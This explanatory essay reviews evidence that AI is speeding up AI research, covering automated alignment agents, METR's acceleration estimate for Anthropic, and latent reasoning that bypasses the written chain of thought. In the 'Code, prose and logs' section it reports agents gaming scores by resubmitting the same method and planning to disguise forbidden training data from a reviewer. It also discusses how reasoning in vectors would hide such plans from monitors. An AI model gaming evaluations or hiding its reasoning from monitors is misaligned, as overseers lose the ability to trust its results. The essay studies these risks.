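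*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) repeated this kind of experiment on ten faults, including deception, hallucination and sycophancy, which here means giving in to a user's mistaken belief. For each fault, four agents surveyed the literature, then five more, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, looked for a way to train it out of a small open model. Two of the three researchers work at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme.

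An agent would propose a training method, describe it in a short paper and write the code. Once a monitoring model had approved the code, the agent trained the small model for about half an hour on one graphics processor and sent it to a separate program for scoring. The agent could see how every earlier method had scored, borrow code from the other agents and try again, for up to 48 hours.

Chen and colleagues measured the share of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect one that each method closed on three to five benchmarks. They combined these shares using a geometric mean, which penalises uneven improvement. With two benchmarks, a method that closed 40 per cent of the gap on one and 10 per cent on the other would score 20 per cent, rather than the 25 per cent an ordinary average would give. A method that failed to improve one of them would score zero. They also disqualified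 any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

For all ten faults, the top-ranked method improved the model on a further benchmark that the agents had not been told about. The gains also held when Chen and colleagues applied the chosen methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The agents reduced the faults but did not remove them. In repeat runs on sycophancy, the complete system closed only about a quarter of the gap.

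For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to devise a method. On all seven faults they covered, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers never saw how their ideas performed and couldn't revise them, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which benefited from luck in the scoring.

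They also found that expert advice on where to begin made no measurable difference once the goal and the scoring were fixed. The 30 runs that started from a researcher's idea did about as well as the 30 in which the agents chose their own direction.

They also had a weaker model help train a stronger one, which is closer to AI research feeding on itself. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, and raised its score to 65 per cent on a behaviour test covering the ten faults. The released version, after Anthropic's full training, scored 72 per cent. The early version had already had some training on good behaviour, and nobody asked Sonnet 5 to make Opus 4.8 more capable.

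### Choosing the question and judging the answer

Anthropic has tried to measure whether Claude can decide what to do next. It collected 129 moments from real work in which a researcher took a detour that later proved unhelpful, showed Claude only what had happened up to that point and asked for the next step. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Opus 4.5's suggestion to the researcher's in 51 per cent of cases in late 2025, and Mythos Preview's in 64 per cent by April 2026.

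In all 129 moments, the person had chosen badly. On a separate set of 127 moments in which the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. If researchers choose badly in one decision out of four, the two figures together imply that the model's suggestion would be better in roughly 31 per cent of decisions. That could still be very helpful to a researcher who can tell which ones, but she can't leave the decisions to the model.

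It is hard to judge whether an agent has handled a whole research question well when there is no score. Developers have sometimes submitted machine-written papers to conferences, where reviewers judge them. In 2025, one of three papers from a system called AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold at a workshop. But reviewers are overworked and inconsistent. When NeurIPS, one of the leading AI conferences, had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many papers and mention only the one that got in.

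Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents another way. They gave an agent the central question from each of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public, so it couldn't look up the answers. Researchers who had written the papers, and had spent months on the same questions, graded the agent's work. One paper was about the "personas" that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about detecting when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data unlike the data it was built for.

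Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for running the model, a separate allowance for graphics processors, its own virtual computer and full access to the web. The six days included a 24-hour extension, which the team granted because both agents had rated their own finished drafts below the standard for acceptance. The team also fixed a software bug and asked for a more readable rewrite, but otherwise did not intervene.

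The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Kirgis and colleagues had asked their collaborators for predictions beforehand, and nine of the eleven who answered this question expected the agents to get stuck on errors. The graders thought the agents' initial hypotheses were reasonable and close to their own early ideas.

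Both papers still failed. On the conference's scale of 1 to 6, the one on personas got a 2 ("reject") and the one on tables got a 1 ("strong reject"). The graders objected to hand-picked or artificial data, experiments with no clear rationale, conclusions that went far beyond the evidence and prose that was very hard to follow. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper on tables, complained that the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work and concluded that no such signal could work.

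According to the logs, the agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on one method after five. The other dropped six approaches within 14 hours, mostly after small tests, and spent the rest of its time writing a paper to argue that what it had failed to build was impossible. Each agent could send its drafts to AI reviewers, and its own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. Neither started over with a new plan, though R&D World reports that they spent only $1,130 and $1,235 of the $3,000.

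Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second task with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, in case the first set-up was to blame. This agent had the opposite problem with money. It spent the full $3,000 in just over two days, leaving almost 100 hours it couldn't use. It found a better, real-world dataset, but again ran weak experiments and contributed nothing new.

The study was small, and the graders knew a machine had written the papers. They might also have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues add that some of their core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. These problems seem unlikely to explain scores of 1 and 2, especially since the AI reviewers raised many of the same complaints. It's harder to say how a newer model would do. The team couldn't use Claude Fable 5, for example, because Anthropic limits what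 the model will do in advanced AI research.

### Why the same model succeeds and fails

Chen and colleagues' agents and the first two that Kirgis and colleagues tested all ran on Claude Opus 4.8, so the difference must come mainly from the tasks and how each team set them up.

Scoring is the most obvious difference. When one of Chen and colleagues' agents had a bad idea, it found out within about half an hour and could copy a better one from the ranking, so it didn't need to recognise a dead end by itself. The agents writing conference papers also got feedback, but it came as pages of criticism that listed a fatal flaw alongside a dozen small ones, and they fixed only the small ones.

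Poor judgement matters less when an agent can make many quick attempts. An agent that can try 150 methods needs only one of them to work, whereas the other agents had to choose a few ideas to test over days of experiments, and they dropped the ambitious ones first.

The two tasks also required different degrees of originality. Of the methods that the agents tried against sycophancy, 98 per cent were variations on one published approach. This was acceptable because the aim was to reduce sycophancy. But a conference paper has to offer something new, and one of Nguyen's complaints was that the agent had largely repeated earlier work.

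Researchers did much of the hard thinking before Chen and colleagues' agents began. They identified the ten faults, worked out what each looks like and built tests for it. When the agents worked towards just one benchmark, their methods did not generalise, so the choice of tests mattered too. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, worry about research for which nobody has a good test, where a result can look convincing but contain a serious error that neither people nor machines notice.

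How much this matters for the loop depends on what kind of research produces AI progress. Anthropic argues that breakthroughs arrive years apart, and that most progress comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If that's right, agents excel at most of the job and fail at a kind of research that is rare. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the work at leading companies is open-ended. Neither group has measured that share, which could easily differ between, say, speeding up training code and finding a new way for models to learn.

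### Putting a number on the whole job

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gave a figure for AI research as a whole, which the company calls the R&D Automation Index. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI finds a problem, solves it and puts the solution into use with nobody involved. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "collaborates" at AL3, doing large parts of a task under close direction, and "leads" at AL4, completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

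Claude led less than 1 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, so Claude was collaborating on about two-thirds of it, still under a person's close direction. None of the work Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

When AI "leads" a task, a person still decides that the task is worth doing, gives the instruction and checks the result. The 26 per cent figure therefore fits well with an AI that is good at carrying out research and poor at choosing it. Nor does the figure mean that people have 26 per cent less to do, because supervising a task takes time and some of the tasks wouldn't exist without AI.

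Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to rate them. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk in having AI evaluate work produced by AI. A rating model might overrate Claude's contribution, or miss a decision that two researchers made in conversation and never wrote down. If such errors stayed the same from February to August, the rise would still be informative even if the level were wrong. But if Claude also began writing more of the records during those months, that change could account for part of the rise.

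Ghaffary noted in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI had published an update earlier that month on its own attempt to automate research. In that post, *Research acceleration*, OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can work under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities.

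AI agents need a good deal of help with long tasks. Help Net Security reported that people had to step in during more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours. That figure excludes failed tasks, so agents must have finished well under half of all tasks of that length correctly without help. Naam's figure of 15 minutes, also from OpenAI's records, is for tasks that models complete reliably, a stricter standard than being able to complete them under supervision.

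Some of the companies' claims are hard to check even when they are specific. In July 2026, OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training of a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the 81-page technical document OpenAI published doesn't mention this. Outsiders seldom see the underlying records, so Perrigo (2026), in *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race*, could present an October report as a rare look at the companies' efforts. METR had a high level of access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

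### Code, prose and logs

Almost all the work described so far was done in forms that people can read. Claude contributes ordinary code to Anthropic's codebase. Staff there judge it partly by whether another engineer can understand it and build on it, and many think it was worse than human code in late 2025 and is now about as good. Nobody could have compiled the automation index if the agents and their supervisors had left no readable records.

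Chen and colleagues built readability into their system. Every agent had to write a short paper justifying its method, data and training settings before it saw any results. A monitor rejected the method if the code did something materially different from what the paper described. The agents shared findings in a common forum and kept their memory between sessions in a file.

The agents' reasoning was also readable, which helped expose cheating. A second monitor read the record of each attempt, including the chain of thought, and found cheating in 39 of 1,601. Most of these agents had resubmitted the same method hoping to get a higher score by chance, and one wrote that "it's just a lottery". In other cases, an agent had planned in plain English how to describe forbidden training data so that the reviewer would let it through. An agent that reasoned in vectors could have made the same plan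 without writing sentences that a monitor could read.

Research written in English can still be difficult for people to follow. The first versions of both papers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues were so hard to understand that the team asked the agents to rewrite them. Even then, the graders found them dense and so full of qualifications that it was often unclear what the agents had done. The code was included and one script reproduced all the results, but the files were scattered across many folders. With enough patience, a person could still reconstruct everything, so the work was badly written but not unreadable in the sense that matters for the argument.

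A much larger share of the work goes unread. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026, and the company's monitors analysed more than a billion of their decisions that month. One automatic system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automatic checks, according to Mint, and about 50 cases a week reach a person. People therefore see about one in 2,000 of the flagged transcripts and hardly any of the rest.

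The weights this research produces are still unreadable. To defend a model against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round its refusals, Chen and colleagues' agents in a few cases combined ordinary training with a direct edit to the direction in the model's vectors that governs refusal. They took that technique from a paper that human researchers published in 2024, and wrote up their work in English.

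## Whether AI progress has sped up, and how much of it is due to AI

A company can hand most of its coding to AI and still improve its models no faster than before, because the extra code might go into minor jobs or researchers might be waiting for chips. Detecting a speedup therefore requires measuring how quickly the models are improving and comparing that with an earlier period. METR did this in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025, and that AI probably accounted for most of the difference.

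### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's researchers worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). They interviewed about 15 key employees and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models. According to the blogger thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, they could also use historical figures for algorithmic efficiency, training compute and headcount, the amount Anthropic spent on running AI agents, and internal documents about research that Claude had done on its own. The interviews left out the most sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld information.

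In return, Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public. METR gave the company a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and disclose whether they depended on redacted material.

METR takes no payment for this work and is funded by donations, though KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that AI companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. METR therefore has some reason to stay on good terms with the companies it assesses.

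### A steeper line

The main public evidence that AI progress has sped up is a graph of Anthropic's benchmark scores on AECI, the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scores of its best models rise roughly in a straight line until about October 2025, and then the line gets steeper. METR estimates that the new slope is 1.9 times the old one, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

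Anthropic had earlier fitted a line through eight of its leading models, ending with Claude Opus 4.6, and found a rise of about 13.6 points a year. Multiplying this by 1.9 gives about 26 points a year, with a confidence interval of about 20 to 38. METR's earlier period isn't quite the same as Anthropic's, so these figures are only rough estimates.

Overall, METR judges that progress is about twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. This range is wider than the confidence interval, which reflects how closely the scores follow the fitted lines, because it also allows for the possibility that the scores are a poor guide to what the models can do. METR limits the claim to "well-specified tasks", where it is clear what counts as success.

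uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of METR's summary, adds that most of the METR staff on the project now hold this view, but that they still disagree among themselves. A marked acceleration would normally be surprising, they say. Research has diminishing returns and progress depends heavily on compute, so something else that goes into research would have to increase a great deal.

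The obvious alternative explanation to AI is compute. Anthropic has been using more of it all along, which raises the scores. But if training compute grows by the same factor every year, the scores should rise in a straight line, and only faster growth would make the line steeper. In Epoch's data, a 2.7-fold increase in compute adds about 6.5 points. If AECI responds in the same way, an extra 12 points in a year would require about six and a half times as much compute as the usual growth would provide. METR had access to the compute figures and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but readers can't check this themselves.

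The estimate also relies on models that nobody outside the company can test. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives their codenames as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training the first in July, the second in August or September and the third in September or October. According to thezvi, if not for these models, one could still argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single large step and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same.

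### A jump or a faster climb

Ord doubts that the line shows the pace of progress has doubled. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, he argues that Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and that such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, he finds that progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before.

Anthropic's figures make this plausible. Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above the company's old trend line, but the later Claude Opus 4.7 was only about 1 point above it. If all 5.8 points were a one-off effect of size, subtracting them from a year's gain of 26 leaves about 20, roughly 1.5 times the old rate. This calculation is not Ord's, but its result is similar to his. It may subtract too much, because some of the jump could have come from better research rather than a bigger model.

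METR's finding about compute doesn't fully answer Ord, because compute can grow in steps while staying on its long-run trend. If a company trains a much larger model every two years, its scores will jump every two years. Progress measured from just before a jump to soon after it would then look like an acceleration, even though nothing about the company's research had changed. The best way to tell a one-off jump from faster research is to wait for later models. After a one-off jump, they should improve at the old rate and stay about the same distance above the old trend line, whereas if research has become faster, that distance should keep growing.

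METR repeated its analysis with different statistical methods and sets of benchmarks, and with some models left out. Almost every version still showed progress at about twice the old pace. This makes it unlikely that one odd benchmark produced the result. But all the versions draw on the same small group of models from a single year, so they can't show whether that year was typical.

The estimated speed-up also depends on the period used as the baseline. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the company's normal pace was 20 per cent higher than the one METR used, the speed-up falls from 1.9 to about 1.6. But Anthropic's staff were already using Claude Code for part of the baseline period, so the old pace may include some help from AI. In that case, the speed-up compared with research by people alone would be larger.

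Anthropic's acceleration also looks smaller when its models are compared with other companies' models than with its own earlier ones. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up, or that its models may have been less closely tuned to the benchmarks than its rivals' models. If it was catching up, part of the gain could have come from ideas its competitors had already found, and Anthropic couldn't keep up that pace once it drew level. 80,000 Hours reports that the economist Karthik Tadepalli checked the point with public data, expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but ended up convinced.

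### Tasks with an answer key

AECI is based on tasks whose answers are easy to check, which METR lists among the reasons it may have overestimated the acceleration. In a March 2026 study, METR found that software maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark. A model can therefore score well even if maintainers would reject much of its work.

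This doesn't by itself mean the measured speed-up is wrong. If maintainers always reject half of the changes that pass, useful work grows at the same rate as the scores. The scores exaggerate the speed-up only if the gap between passing a test and doing useful work is widening. That could well happen when companies train their models on more and more tasks that a program can mark.

In mathematics, benchmarks seem to understate progress. METR points out that improvement in the models' scores on mathematics benchmarks has not sped up much, although AI is now helping to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. METR also says that AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects. METR doesn't know how far the doubling applies to broader, less clearly defined work. In AI research, such work would include choosing what to study, which Claude still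 does much worse than a researcher at her best.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the present acceleration. If Anthropic's old pace is 1 and its new pace is 2, then on the simplest reading AI contributes 0.8 of the increase. The company would be working at a pace of 1.2 without AI, so AI makes its research about 67 per cent faster. If Ord is right that the new pace is only 1.4, AI contributes 0.32. The pace without it would be 1.08, so AI makes the research about 30 per cent faster.

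Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80 per cent, and METR describes the figure as very uncertain. The public case for it includes interviews with staff. One researcher told METR that Anthropic was finding promising directions because people could "spam 10 ideas at Claude" and see which ones worked. The timing also fits, since the line gets steeper at about the time Claude became able to write code by itself for hours.

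The argument from timing is weaker than it looks, because METR believes other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. 80,000 Hours says that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it but would not explain why it has continued. METR thinks AI's contribution then grew until it became the main cause. For progress to stay this fast throughout, AI's contribution must have grown about as fast as the other effects faded. This could have happened, but the published scores can't confirm it, because they would look the same whichever cause was responsible.

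Staff told METR that Claude still speeds up research mainly by helping people rather than by working fully autonomously, though there were signs that autonomous work would soon contribute more. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR had criticised the company for overlooking that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do the whole job. Going by the November findings, AI's effect on research has roughly followed that pattern.

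Estimates of when AI might fully automate AI research vary widely. Benjamin Todd, quoted by thezvi, extrapolates the share of research that Claude "leads" at Anthropic and gets close to full automation by the end of 2027. His extrapolation relies on a steep rise over only six months, as rated by Anthropic's own models. In February 2026, a simple model by Thomas Kwa of METR predicted 99 per cent automation in about 2032, but it predates the new evidence.

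### Twelve times as productive

Anthropic's employees report much larger gains than METR found. In informal polls on Slack in October, users of the company's most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. This was double what they had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5.

METR treats the polls as very weak evidence. Staff answered them with little effort, and a faster employee doesn't make the company faster by the same amount. A researcher who does 55 per cent of her work 12 times as fast and the rest at the old speed finishes only about twice as fast overall. Even if she did everything 12 times as fast, she might spend much of the time she saved waiting for experiments. The polls are therefore compatible with a doubling, or with a much smaller gain if people were exaggerating.

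Anthropic's earlier staff surveys drew similar complaints. In its review of the February risk report, METR warned that the report's survey questions were not detailed enough, and that earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. In a later survey about Mythos Preview, staff estimated a fourfold productivity gain. Redwood Research, in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, asked what the exact question was and how long people had spent answering it. If Anthropic didn't think the survey meant much, Redwood argued, it should say so or stop publishing the results. Redwood also wanted the company's leaders to give their own estimates of the speed-up, with a precise definition and some explanation, even if part of the evidence had to stay secret.

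### What the redactions leave

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, has replied to Ord that the benchmark line isn't METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic left unredacted. METR also says that the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. If Shlegeris is right, the public argument is weaker than the full one, and criticism of the benchmark line doesn't weaken METR's conclusion much.

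But the hidden evidence doesn't seem to have been decisive. METR says that much of it has several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's are very unsure how to fit it together. The public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than METR considers ideal. Outsiders can reasonably give some weight to independent researchers becoming more convinced after seeing the data, but can't check whether those researchers interpreted it correctly.

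Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a reply that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. But he wrote that the details of what is driving the speed-up are commercially sensitive, and that publishing them might show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of how fast it is moving in the coming weeks.

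Several people changed their forecasts after reading the report. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who studies these risks, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. He now says he was seriously wrong and takes the report as a reason to expect superintelligence within one or two years. thezvi changed his views only slightly, because the companies had been making similar claims for some time.

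### Anthropic's estimates and its own threshold

Anthropic's published estimates of its acceleration have tended to rise. In September 2026, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the model's technical document, put the speed-up at a factor of at least 1.5. The card for Claude Haiku 5.5 later put it at 1.7. METR's estimate was 1.9 because it included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. A company's public figures will lag behind its research whenever its best models are unreleased.

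Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of the pace of progress as a threshold. By that point, the company plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. *AI hallucinating misleading information*, a LessWrong post on Anthropic's August risk report, says that the company measured its models improving faster than a straight line would predict, but not yet at "a doubling over pre-AI-assisted rates of progress".

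METR's *Updates* for 5 November include a companion review of the August report's section on automated research. METR compared the public version with a private one and found that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration". Anthropic had said publicly that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private numbers. That is below two, but no measurement of this kind is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. The difference matters a great deal for a policy with a threshold at 2, but very little for understanding how much progress has sped up.

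According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic has since stated in its IPO filing that it has crossed the threshold, based on its current pace and what it expects from its next models. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*, a news report on the prospectus, quotes a warning to investors that using AI in research may improve Anthropic's models faster than the company can develop safety measures for them.

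### Signs of acceleration elsewhere

METR studied only Anthropic, but Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* covered the industry as a whole. It compared trends in four measures, including the ECI and METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that a model can complete half the time. Epoch found that several had clearly accelerated, seemingly starting when companies released the first reasoning models in 2024. It warned that progress may have sped up less on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

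That acceleration began well before Claude could work alone for hours. It coincided with a new way of training models to reason at length, so a good idea may be enough to speed up progress without much automation of research. A good idea could also explain part of the change at Anthropic in late 2025.

Revenue is another possible sign, but industry totals can mislead. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. Most of this speed-up could be due to a change in the mix of companies. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so total growth speeds up as Anthropic becomes a larger part of it. For example, one company might have revenue of 100 and grow 3.5-fold every year, while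 another has revenue of 10 and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, although neither company's growth has sped up.

A more direct test is whether people are discovering more with the help of AI. For METR's short note *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* (August 2026), Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush plotted all the public records they could find and looked for changes in slope. Discoveries of software security flaws had accelerated sharply. Results in mathematics had accelerated somewhat, though these are harder to count. Optimisations, meaning more efficient ways to carry out a computation, had not accelerated dramatically.

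Optimisations are the closest of these to AI research, so their slow progress is a reason for caution about METR's later finding. It's not a very strong reason, because Cunningham and Rush used only public discoveries and think companies may well be keeping others secret. An AI company has much more reason to hide a method that makes training cheaper than to hide a proof.

Naam's figure of 15 minutes is the length of research task that OpenAI's models complete reliably without supervision, whereas most of the speed-up at Anthropic comes from people working with the models. A researcher can get a lot done with an assistant that needs checking every 15 minutes, so both findings could be right, particularly as they concern different companies. But Naam's evidence makes it harder to argue that the present speed-up will continue once people are less involved.

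### Why a doubled pace may not last

Progress can double in speed and still fall short of the growth condition for self-sustaining acceleration.

Suppose that AI has just doubled the pace of research and that staff and compute stop growing. If the total elasticity, E, is 0.6, each further doubling of algorithmic efficiency cuts the rate of progress to about 76 per cent of what it was, and after two and a half doublings progress is back to its old pace. If E is 1.2, the rate rises instead, and doubles again after five doublings of efficiency. The two cases look the same when the pace has just doubled, so we can't infer E from METR's measurement of the pace.

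Anthropic also kept increasing its compute during the year that METR studied. METR is confident that this increase didn't cause the acceleration, but progress might still have slowed without it, because there might have been too few chips for all the experiments that Claude made possible.

80,000 Hours describes how the speed-up might continue. The time needed for two years of progress would fall from one year to six months, then three months, then six weeks. This assumes that every gain in speed leads to another one just as large. That may turn out to be true, but it is the point in dispute, and one observed doubling doesn't establish it.

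METR sees a significant risk of faster acceleration. It found no evidence that algorithms, data, training compute or compute for experiments would be a serious bottleneck over the next 12 months, and it found signs that some growth rates had recently risen further. However, its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information, and it isn't confident in its current assessment. Anthropic redacted the analysis, so outsiders can't tell why compute isn't expected to be a problem. The company may have learned to make progress without more compute, or it may have plenty more on order. Only the first explanation would suggest that progress could sustain itself.

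In its main published findings, METR doesn't attribute any of the speed-up to unreadable work. The researcher who described trying ten ideas on Claude was talking about a person choosing among results, and the code Claude contributes to Anthropic is ordinary code. The redacted evidence might include something different. In *AI 2027*, a fourfold speed-up arrives with latent reasoning in the spring of 2027. Anthropic appears to have doubled its pace a few months earlier than the scenario would have predicted, and nothing in the public evidence suggests it needed unreadable work to do so.

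## Reasoning in vectors instead of words

In *AI 2027*, latent reasoning catches on because a vector holds far more information than a token. The difference in size is real, but in experiments so far, the gains from latent reasoning have mostly been small or have come from models that also did more computation.

### How narrow the written channel is

A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens chooses one of them at each step, and specifying that choice takes at most about 17 bits (yes-or-no answers). The vector from which the model computes the choice might consist of 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, or about 65,000 bits in total. One vector therefore has room for as much information as nearly 4,000 tokens.

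Both figures are upper limits. A token that the model had a 90 per cent chance of writing carries only about 0.15 bits. The vector's limit overstates useful information even more, because it counts every pattern of bits the vector could store, including patterns the model cannot tell apart. If changing the last few bits of a number makes no difference to the next layer, those bits carry no useful information. Extra information also helps only if the model has learned in training to store it in the vector and use it.

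A model also keeps vectors for every earlier token at every layer, in a store called the key-value cache, and uses them as it processes later tokens. But information in the cache can only move upwards through the layers. Suppose a model with 60 layers works out an intermediate result at layer 40. At the next token, layers 41 to 60 can look the result up, but layers 1 to 40 can't. If the model needs all 60 layers for the next stage of the problem, it has to write the result down as a token and read it back in.

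Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that any sufficiently long series of dependent steps must pass through the written chain of thought. Latent reasoning removes this restriction by feeding vectors back into the early layers.

### Coconut

In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) use a method called Coconut to have a model reason in vectors instead of words. They criticize written reasoning because a model spends nearly the same computation on each word, though most words are there for fluency and a few require difficult planning.

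Coconut skips the step in which a model reduces its last layer's output to a token. After a marker that starts the latent reasoning, the model feeds the last layer's vector directly back to the first layer as the next input. It repeats this a fixed number of times, then a second marker switches it back to ordinary text to write its answer.

Because a language model has never seen inputs like these, Hao and colleagues train it in stages. It first learns from problems with written solutions. Then they replace the first step of every solution with one or two vectors, then the first two steps, and so on until no written reasoning remains. They score the model only on the text that comes after the vectors, so the vectors don't have to reproduce the missing sentences as long as they help the model predict that text.

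Hao and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2, a small model, using three benchmarks. GSM8k consists of school mathematics problems. ProntoQA and ProsQA consist of logic puzzles about invented creatures, and ProsQA is harder because it has more dead ends. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Method | GSM8k | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written chain of thought | 42.9 | 98.8 | 77.5 |
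| Answer only, no reasoning | 16.5 | 93.8 | 76.7 |
| Coconut | 34.1 | 99.8 | 97.0 |
| Same stages, steps removed and nothing put in their place | 21.6 | 99.9 | 95.5 |
| Same stages, blank tokens instead of vectors | 24.1 | 100.0 | 96.6 |
| Coconut without the stages | 14.4 | 52.4 | 76.1 |

Written reasoning scored clearly higher than Coconut on mathematics, though it used about three times as many tokens. Coconut scored almost 20 points higher on ProsQA, but a model that went through the same training stages without any vectors did nearly as well, so most of that gain must come from the training schedule. The vectors did help on mathematics, where Coconut beat blank tokens by ten points. Coconut also needed written solutions to learn from, and without the stages it did no better than a model that answered straight away.

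Hao and colleagues think Coconut does well on ProsQA because a vector can represent several possible next steps at once, while a token commits the model to one. To test this, they made the model switch back to text partway through and looked at the probabilities of its next word. In one puzzle, the model's highest probability after one vector was 0.33, for one of the creatures. After two vectors, it gave 0.87 to a creature on a different branch. This resembles a breadth-first search, which explores many paths side by side before settling on one.

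Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, trained four small language models on ProsQA by Coconut's method, then removed the vectors. Accuracy fell by at most one percentage point. When they decoded the vectors, the final answer already dominated at the start, whereas models that reasoned in writing worked through the intermediate creatures first. The Coconut models seem to have found the answer in a single pass and then copied it from vector to vector.

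*Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) likewise concludes that Coconut's vectors act mainly as placeholders and tend to pick up shortcuts in the data. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) argues that one chess-playing model's skill lies in its weights rather than in the vectors it passes back to itself.

But the effect is sometimes real. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also trained tiny models on a simplified version of ProsQA without first teaching them ordinary language. One with four layers scored 96 per cent with its vectors and 16 per cent without them, and the vectors showed signs of holding several candidates at once. Pre-training on text may interfere with this, because it teaches a model to settle on one token by its last layers. The removal test also doesn't show whether the vectors help with mathematics, where Hao and colleagues had found a real benefit.

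### Repeating the same layers

A model can also write its reasoning down but do more unwritten computation before each token. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with 3.5 billion weights that works this way. Two layers turn the text into vectors, a core of four layers processes them repeatedly, and two more layers turn the result into probabilities for the next token. The core's first pass starts from random numbers, and each later pass starts from the previous pass's output. Every pass also receives the vectors for the original text, so the question is always part of the input. With 32 passes, the model applies 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers in sequence, although it has only eight distinct layers.

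During training, the number of passes varied at random around an average of 32, so the model learned to work with different amounts of computation. To save memory, the training program traced errors back through only the last eight passes.

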